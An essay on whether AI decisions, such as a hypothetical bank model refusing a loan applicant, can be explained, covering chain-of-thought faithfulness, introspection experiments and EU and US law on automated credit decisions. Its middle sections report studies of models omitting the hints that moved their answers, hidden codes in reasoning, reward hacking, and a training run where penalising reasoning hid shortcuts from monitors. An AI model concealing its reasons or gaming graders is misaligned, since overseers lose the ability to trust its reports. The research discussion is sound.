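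One is *bridging*, finding a concept of ours that corresponds to the alien one well enough to be useful. The two concepts may be similar or partly overlap, as a verbal description captures some of what a painting shows. They may also play corresponding roles. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their content differs, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand. Bridging could give Lucie an approximate reason in ordinary words, but the approximation might fail in her case, and she would have no way to tell.

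The other remedy is *integration*, which means learning the alien concept. A simple version is to introduce a word, "gloobish", and define it as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but this is useless as an explanation. If the bank told Lucie that it refused her because she was gloobish, she would learn only that she had whatever feature leads the system to refuse people. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, as "gold" stands for a metal and not for "whatever chemists call gold". They are unsure how people could achieve this, since we usually borrow words from speakers we think know more than we do, and an AI system may not know anything. They suggest that examples might be enough in simple cases.

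Lisa Schut and colleagues tried teaching by example in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns of activation that distinguished the continuation it chose at a given position from the inferior ones it had considered. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the pattern only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also compared the patterns with those in human games, to remove ideas that players already had.

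Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in further examples, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. Nobody gave them a definition of the patterns, and the researchers didn't need one to show that the grandmasters had learned something from AlphaZero.

It is less clear that the grandmasters acquired the program's own concept. Only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Different ideas can also lead to the same move in every puzzle on the test, so the results don't determine which idea the players learned. The experiment is still better evidence than a plausible label, because the players might not have improved.

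John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should coin new words for machine concepts that we lack and for human concepts that we want machines to learn. Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. They made one word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied.

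Length and variety are human concepts, so these demonstrations show people teaching a word to a model. With alien content, people have to learn from the model instead, and a new word is only a start. The grandmasters needed examples and years of prior expertise. A bank that coined a word for some pattern in SmartCredit would still have to teach it to Lucie, most naturally by showing her other customers' files.

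## Can a model's own account of its reasons serve as the explanation?

A human loan officer would tell Lucie his reasons without having to coin a word for her or show her other customers' files, and he could do so without knowing anything about his brain. Cappelen and Dever base the last argument of *Making AI Intelligible* on this point, which they call indisputable. They infer that explanation doesn't require knowing how the brain computes. They then find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant, which would make studying a network's internals the wrong way to pursue explainable AI. By the book's final sentence they are more definite, and describe this approach as "bound to fail".

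Something unnecessary can still be relevant. Doctors set broken bones for centuries without X-rays, but with X-rays they can see fractures they would otherwise miss.

Knowledge of the brain can expose mistakes in the same way. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's foot to the half that controlled his speech and a snowy scene to the other half. His left hand, which the other half controlled, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His answer was plausible, but because the researchers knew which half had received which picture, they could tell that the snow was the more likely cause.

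The argument also fits poorly with Cappelen and Dever's own method. Their theory of meaning removes whatever is true only of humans, and they suggest that a theory of reasons for AI might do the same. But perhaps people can manage without knowledge of one another's brains only because they have other ways of checking what they tell each other. If so, managing without that knowledge is one of the human features the method should remove.

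### How well do people know their own reasons?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people are often wrong about what caused their choices. In one experiment, they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

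Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behavior much as an onlooker would, by working out what could plausibly have influenced it. In several of their experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation gave about the same explanations as those who had been in it.

A shopper's answer could still be right about the reason she acted on. Suppose she looked at the stockings from left to right, and the last pair seemed to have the finest knit. Then she did choose it for its knit, and position explains only why the knit seemed finer. But anyone who used her answer to predict her choice after the shop rearranged the stockings would probably be wrong.

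These results weaken Cappelen and Dever's premise without refuting it. Cappelen and Dever treat explaining and justifying as parts of one cluster of activities, and people may be better at justifying their choices than at explaining them. Still, Nisbett and Wilson discovered the mistake by comparing many people's choices, without examining anyone's brain. This supports the claim that knowledge of internal structure is unnecessary, at least when such comparisons are possible.

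In ordinary life, other checks limit how far a stated reason can differ from the real one. The loan officer's colleagues can see how he treats the next applicant with similar debts and ask him about any difference. They know from their own experience what worries a lender and how a long Friday can affect judgement. He may also lose his job if someone discovers from the files that he invents his reasons.

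Some of these checks work badly for a machine, since nobody knows from experience what it is like to be SmartCredit, or whether it is like anything. Others work better, because the bank can run Lucie's application a thousand times, changing one entry each time, while a loan officer would remember the earlier versions. The comparison with people therefore gives no general reason to trust or distrust a model's account of itself.

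### What the words mean and what moved the model

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Suppose Lucie's bank replaces SmartCredit with such a model, which writes that she missed a payment in March and is therefore a high risk. We can ask what this sentence means, and also whether the missed payment caused the model's verdict.

The sentence seems easy to interpret. Chalmers describes chains of thought as "pre-interpreted" because they already consist of sentences in a natural language. If the model's words have their usual meanings, which some philosophers dispute, Lucie understands the sentence at once and can check it against her bank statements. But the sentence could be clear and true and still have played no part in producing the verdict. Chalmers warns that chains of thought are often *unfaithful*, meaning that they misdescribe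 the process that produced the answer, and that they probably leave out a great deal. If a model doesn't use written reasoning to reach its answers, any reasoning that someone gets it to write plays no part in producing them.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful in several ways, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each with a test:

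- The model may have settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning, so that the text only rationalises it. Researchers test for this by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions the cue.
- The model may need to write something, because each word gives it another round of computation, although what the words say doesn't reflect that computation. Here researchers alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relies on what the text says.
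- The text may contain a hidden code, in its choice or order of words. Researchers reword it while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing some work that a reader couldn't see.

The hidden code shows that even the meaning of the text isn't always settled. If a model used "recent" for applicants from certain streets and "new" for everyone else, Lucie would understand every word of the explanation she received and still miss part of what it conveyed.

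### How often do models mention what changed their answer?

*Lie to Me* (Young 2026) describes the best-known test with cues, in which Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

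Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Some switches may have had other causes, since any change of wording can alter an uncertain answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, but the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge it.

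Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, Young first searched for phrases that suggested acknowledgement, such as "the professor said", and used a panel of three models only when the search found nothing.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the search and panel |
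|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row shows how important it is to read the text correctly. A model might write that a professor favours B, then write that it will work the problem out independently, and then answer B. The text mentions the professor's opinion but doesn't give it as the reason for the answer. The precondition claim holds for explanations of this kind, because researchers have to determine what reason the text gives before they can find out whether that reason led to the answer.

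The figures also depend on the hints and on what counts as acknowledging them, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported, and attributed the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard of acknowledgement.

Lucie would do worse than these numbers suggest if the bank sent her only the model's final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a related study, used keywords to look for the hint separately in the reasoning and in the answer. It found the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of the 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the model, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent.

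Most of the evidence about the strongest models of late 2026 comes from the companies that make them. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing. It can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. When a model can complete a task this way, any reasoning it does write may contribute nothing to the answer. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models by these results.

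Some models can also reshape their reasoning on request. Google found that its Gemini 4 Argon model is no better at this than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, after accounting for the length of the reasoning. That offers limited reassurance, because Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. A model that can disguise its reasoning may not do so, but the ability makes its reasoning weaker evidence.

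### Penalising the words

Training can make what a model writes differ from what it does. Models sometimes learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that made them use hints more, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

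Google came across a related effect by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). According to a passage that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms connected with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

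The obvious explanation is that the penalty changed the model's wording. A model can lower such a penalty by changing what it writes, whether or not it changes what it does, and training can have this effect without the model planning to conceal anything. A comparison from Google supports this explanation. In a similar run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

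The run was small and didn't produce a model that anyone uses, so the figures may not hold for other models. But they show that a model's written reasons and the factors behind its decisions can change in opposite directions during training. If Lucie's bank penalised its model whenever a written reason mentioned an applicant's address, addresses might disappear from the letters while the refusals still depended on them just as much.

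We can't tell from Google's measurements whether the model had reasons, in the fuller sense, for the shortcuts it didn't mention. A state inside the model may have represented the solution as a way to fool the grader, in which case the text omitted a consideration that the model used. Or the model may have acquired a habit of writing such solutions, with no state that represented them as shortcuts. The text is the same in both cases, so we would have to look inside the model to find out.

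### Do a model's explanations help us predict it?

An explanation that leaves things out can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior. In one task, a model read a patient's details, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

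If the predictors' accuracy is $A_{\text{without}}$ before they receive the explanation and $A_{\text{with}}$ afterwards, the explanation's score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

The score is the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the explanation provides. If the predictors go from 80 per cent correct to 86, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, and the score is 0.3. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37.

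They also found that, unlike the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, models had an advantage in explaining themselves. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this to show that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model could also have this advantage if it was only guessing. If it explains a diagnosis by working out what would usually matter in such a case, its guess will reflect the same learned assumptions as its diagnoses. The guess could therefore help predict those diagnoses even if the model had no access to its own reasoning.

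The explanations also sometimes failed badly. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors answered wrongly after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men.

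The principle GPT-5.2 stated is easy to understand, but if it had determined the answer, the swap would have made no difference. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the failures may be due to chance. Most misleading explanations were of a different kind. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

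### Can a model report its own states?

Researchers can distinguish self-knowledge from good guessing by putting a model into a state that it couldn't infer from the text in front of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. The difference should represent something like "all caps". In an unrelated conversation, they told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In the clearest cases, the model reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't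 have inferred the answer from its own output.

A model that always said yes would be counted as detecting every injection, so the test needs trials in which the researchers inject nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits a model with introspective awareness only if it reports an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't. The researchers tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, a model from Google, at the most favourable setting. For 242 of them, the model detected the injection at least 32 per cent of the time.

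A model's denial that it noticed something is poor evidence that it didn't. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model, which normally denied that anything had happened. When they read off what its intermediate layers would have predicted, they found clear signs that it had detected the injection, though these faded in the last few layers. When they then gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. Before they tried the document, someone who relied on the model's answers would have concluded that it couldn't detect injections, even though its intermediate layers showed that it could.

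These experiments tested models from around 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the results are still far from what Lucie needs. The models had to name a single concept that the experimenters had artificially strengthened, and they failed most of the time. Reporting that Lucie missed a payment takes more than naming a concept. Even a model that could report representing the missed payment might be unable to report accurately whether that representation affected its verdict.

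### Checking a stated reason

When the bank's model writes that Lucie is a high risk because she missed a payment, the bank has a hypothesis about the model. It could test the hypothesis in three ways:

1. It can remove the missed payment from her file and leave the rest alone. If the payment counted against her, her score should improve. The bank should look at the score as well as the decision, because her debts might be enough for a refusal on their own.
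2. It can keep the file as it is and change the written reasoning, by deleting the sentence about the payment or replacing it with one about something else. If the model relies on what it wrote, this should affect the score, while a mere rewording should not.
3. It can leave both the file and the reasoning alone and run the internal test proposed for SmartCredit, which changes only the activation that represents the missed payment. Again, the score should improve.

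The engineer uses the content of the sentence to guide all of these tests, since it determines which entry to remove, which rewordings keep the meaning and which activation to look for. This is an advantage over SmartCredit, where she had to come up with the hypothesis herself. But the third test also needs evidence, separate from the model's own words, that the activation represents missed payments.

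Often the bank could stop after the first test, as Nisbett and Wilson could after moving from pair to pair along their table. The internal test matters most when changing the input doesn't settle the question. For example, if the model can infer from Lucie's other entries that she has probably missed a payment, deleting the missed-payment entry may change little, and the bank could wrongly conclude that the missed payment didn't count.

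The bank should also test factors the model did not mention, such as Lucie's new job. The missed payment might pass all three tests but account for only 5 points of her score, while the job accounts for 100. The model would then have given her one of its reasons clearly and truthfully, but she would spend her appeal arguing about a reason that had little effect on her score.

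## What do laws on automated decisions require an explanation to say?

A bank that has tested its model knows which entries changed Lucie's score, but it still has to decide what to tell her. According to *Making AI Intelligible*, she is entitled to "a justifying reason for the rejection". The book's bibliography includes legal studies of the European "right to explanation". Under a right of this kind, Cappelen and Dever's objection would matter in practice, because a bank that had to state its model's reasons could not lawfully use a model whose contents nobody could determine.

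Whether the law has this effect depends on what a lawful explanation must contain. It might require the bank to know what its inputs mean, for instance that a certain column records missed payments, or to know what the score means. Or it might require the bank to know the reasons inside the model, in which case the bank would have to interpret some of the internal states that produced the score. European and American rules clearly require the bank to understand its inputs. They require less understanding of the score, and very little of internal states.

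### What the GDPR means by "logic"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant request human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

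Article 15 also lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of such decisions only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case much like Lucie's.

A woman identified in the judgment as CK wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the information she received indicated that her credit was very good.

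An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had already complied. CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

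The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It based this partly on the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English version has "logic". So the logic of a decision in this sense need not be a chain of reasoning that a system went through.

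The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty. Cappelen and Dever would agree that Lucie learns nothing useful from a printout of the weights, but they object that the weights don't refer to credit, while the Court objected that a customer couldn't follow such a formula. The difference matters for a formula as simple as income minus debt. Lucie would understand it if the bank printed it in a letter, as long as she knew what the two inputs recorded. She wouldn't need an interpretation of anything between the inputs and the result.

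For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation assigns no meaning to a network's internal states.

A bank can satisfy two parts of the judgment without deciding what any activation means, though both may seem to demand more. First, the court remarked that people can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand "the reasons which led to that decision". Such a reason can be explanatory, such as a short time in a job, even if the system didn't weigh it as a consideration. Second, the phrase "actually applied" rules out a plausible story about some other procedure. The agency therefore had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had sent CK and the profile that lost her the contract. A bank can meet this requirement by rerunning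 its model and checking that what it tells Lucie is true of the model.

A data protection authority or a court can do some of the checking for the person who receives the explanation. If a company thinks some of the information is a trade secret or would reveal other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may have. An expert there could use the formula, although it would be useless in a letter to Lucie.

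### When is a file or a score inaccurate?

The GDPR does presuppose that the inputs have content. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty as explaining which personal data the company used and how. People have a separate right to check their data and have mistakes corrected. A "1" in SmartCredit's file can be a mistake only if it records something about Lucie, such as a missed payment.

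What the GDPR assumes about the score is less clear. The bank has to explain the score's consequences, which requires knowing only how it uses the number. But the Court also treated CK's credit profile as personal data that she could have access to. If Lucie could demand a *correction* of her score of 550, a court would have to decide whether the score is about her risk or about what the old assessors would have said. The Court did not decide whether a score can be inaccurate.

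A lender also cannot always avoid these duties by buying its scores from another company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that judgment, producing a score already counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

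### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a further right to an explanation, which applies even if a human made the decision. The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must clearly explain what part the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note in their legal opinion on the article, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, that the systems it covers include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

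Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the article covers any use of a system's output that is liable to influence the result substantially. It would probably cover a loan officer who refuses Lucie after considering her file and her score of 550. However, the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If SmartCredit's score leads to a refusal without human involvement, Lucie's right to an explanation comes from the GDPR.

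Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses on the same list. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it doesn't affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies.

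A bank could still argue that it doesn't have to comply with Article 86 yet. The article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those that start in December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this would exempt the bank from Article 86 for as long as it didn't significantly change SmartCredit's design. The amending regulation doesn't mention Article 86 in connection with either the delay or the exemption, so until a court or regulator clarifies this, Lucie would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

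To comply with Article 86, the bank has to know its own procedure and how its staff used the score. The "main elements" of a decision might also include the facts about Lucie that lowered the score, which would require the bank to understand the score's inputs. The wording does not refer to what the system's internal states represent.

### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people to the specific principal reasons why a lender refused them credit. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

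The same commentary requires little justification in the reasons a lender gives. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short, or why it mattered. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender can identify these explanatory reasons from the inputs and their effect on the score.

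To choose the principal reasons, a lender can compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The commentary accepts both methods. They can give different answers because they use different baselines, just as attribution methods give different answers when the baseline changes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, said in a 2022 circular that the duty also applies when lenders use complex algorithms. A lender isn't allowed to use a model that prevents it from identifying the specific reasons for a refusal. If the lender finds those reasons with a method that approximates the model after the fact, it must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

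A second circular, from 2023, considers an algorithm that leads a lender to refuse an applicant because of their profession. The lender might want to give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, since it thinks this is why the profession matters. The agency thought this would probably break the rule and that the lender should name the profession. On this view, even a reasonable interpretation of what the model had inferred does not replace the input that made the difference.

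Such circulars set out the agency's view of existing law, and it can withdraw them. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of these two before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

### Three letters to Lucie

Suppose the bank lends only to people who score at least 620. Its tests show that Lucie would have scored 650 if she had been in her job for five years instead of five months, and 555 if she had not missed a payment in March. A letter like this would probably satisfy the GDPR:

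> We refused your application automatically because our program, SmartCredit, gave you a score of 550. We lend only to people who score at least 620, and we use the score to estimate the risk that a borrower will not repay. The program used your income, debts, payment record, and time in your job and at your address. We trained it to match the assessments our staff gave past applicants. Your short time in your job lowered your score the most. With five years in your job and everything else the same, you would have scored 650 and we would have approved the loan. Without the missed payment in March, you would have scored 555, which is still too low. You can send us your comments, contest the decision or ask a member of staff to review it.

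If a loan officer made the decision, the bank could write a letter for Article 86:

> A loan officer refused your application after reading your file and considering your score of 550 from an AI system. Our officers normally refuse people who score below 620, but they can make exceptions. The officer did not make one for you because you started your job five months ago and the repayments would take up half your income.

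In an American notice, the statement of reasons could be much shorter:

> The principal reason for our decision was your length of employment.

The table shows what the bank would have to know to make the main statements in these letters. The last row contains a statement that none of the letters makes.

| Statement | What the bank has to know | Claim about internal states? |
|---|---|---|
| You scored 550 and we lend from 620 | Its own cut-off | No |
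| We use the score to estimate the risk that a borrower will not repay | What it takes the score to mean | No |
| You started your job five months ago | What an input records, and that the entry is true | No |
| With five years in your job you would have scored 650 | What the input records, and the result of a rerun | No |
| The officer could have made an exception | Its own procedure | No |
| SmartCredit gave you 550 because it took you to be likely to lose your job | What an internal state represents, and that it lowered the score | Yes |

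The bank could even treat the score of 550 only as evidence, and state how often borrowers with similar scores repaid instead of saying what the score estimates.

Real letters would be harder to write. In Cappelen and Dever's story, SmartCredit receives about 100,000 numbers, many of them from Lucie's social media accounts. The bank knows what each number records, but it can't list them all, and a summary such as "your online activity" would tell her almost nothing. The 2023 circular warned American lenders against such vagueness, giving "purchasing history" as an example. To find a short, accurate description, the bank might have to discover which groups of inputs the network treats alike. Studying the network's internal states could help, although the letter would still mention only inputs.

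### Does Lucie need to know why her job counted?

Even the longest letter may not satisfy Lucie. Suppose she left one secure government post for another. She wants to argue that this doesn't make her a risk, but she can't tell from the letter whether SmartCredit treated the new job as a sign of unstable income or merely reproduced the old assessors' prejudice. Cappelen and Dever could say that she still lacks the reason she needs.

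However, the GDPR gives Lucie the right to contest the decision before a human being. The reviewer doesn't need to know what SmartCredit represented to judge whether moving between two secure jobs makes anyone less likely to repay. Lucie needs to know that her job affected the decision so that she can raise the relevant facts. She then needs the bank to justify its decision, which it could do even if SmartCredit had no reasons.

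Another GDPR rule comes closer to requiring an account of what a model's internal states mean. Even where the regulation permits automated decisions, it generally forbids companies to base them on sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity or health. Suppose Lucie's file doesn't mention her ethnicity, but an activation in SmartCredit tracks it through her address and shopping habits. The bank could compare refusal rates to find out whether refusals correlate with ethnicity, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the network had inferred people's ethnicity or had only used facts correlated with it. If a court thought this difference mattered, it would need the kind of evidence that probes and interventions provide. The court might avoid the question by asking only whether someone could infer ethnicity from the inputs. But addresses often reveal something about ethnicity, so a strict version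 of that test could exclude much ordinary credit data.

### Whose reasons does the law want?

One could object that the relevant reasons in law are the *lender's*, not SmartCredit's. The wording gives this view some support. Article 86 requires the organisation that uses the system to explain the decision it took, and American notices give the creditor's reasons. On this view, the bank also determines what the score means. If it refuses everyone below 620, a score of 550 means that the applicant falls outside its lending policy, whatever the network may have been tracking.

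This is plausible for the score, as it was for the adding network in the warehouse. Cappelen and Dever would accept only part of it. They agree that people who build credit systems want the outputs to mean that a client is a low or high risk. On their theory, this wish doesn't settle the meaning, although the bank's use of the score can influence it. But the bank can't make its reading true. If it treats 550 as a warning of default, people with that score may still repay as reliably as anyone else.

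The lender's reasons aren't enough for the law either. "You scored below 620" accurately states the bank's reason, but it isn't enough under Regulation B. In CK's case, the phone company made the final decision, but the credit agency had to explain how it arrived at her profile. In both cases, the applicant can find out what the score was based on.

A defender of the view could reply that the bank has adopted SmartCredit as its lending policy, so whatever lowers a score is one of the bank's own reasons. A bank that used a printed table of points could say this, because its managers could read the table before adopting it. But the managers of Lucie's bank have to test SmartCredit to find out how much a new job counts, and until they do, they can't tell her what their policy is.
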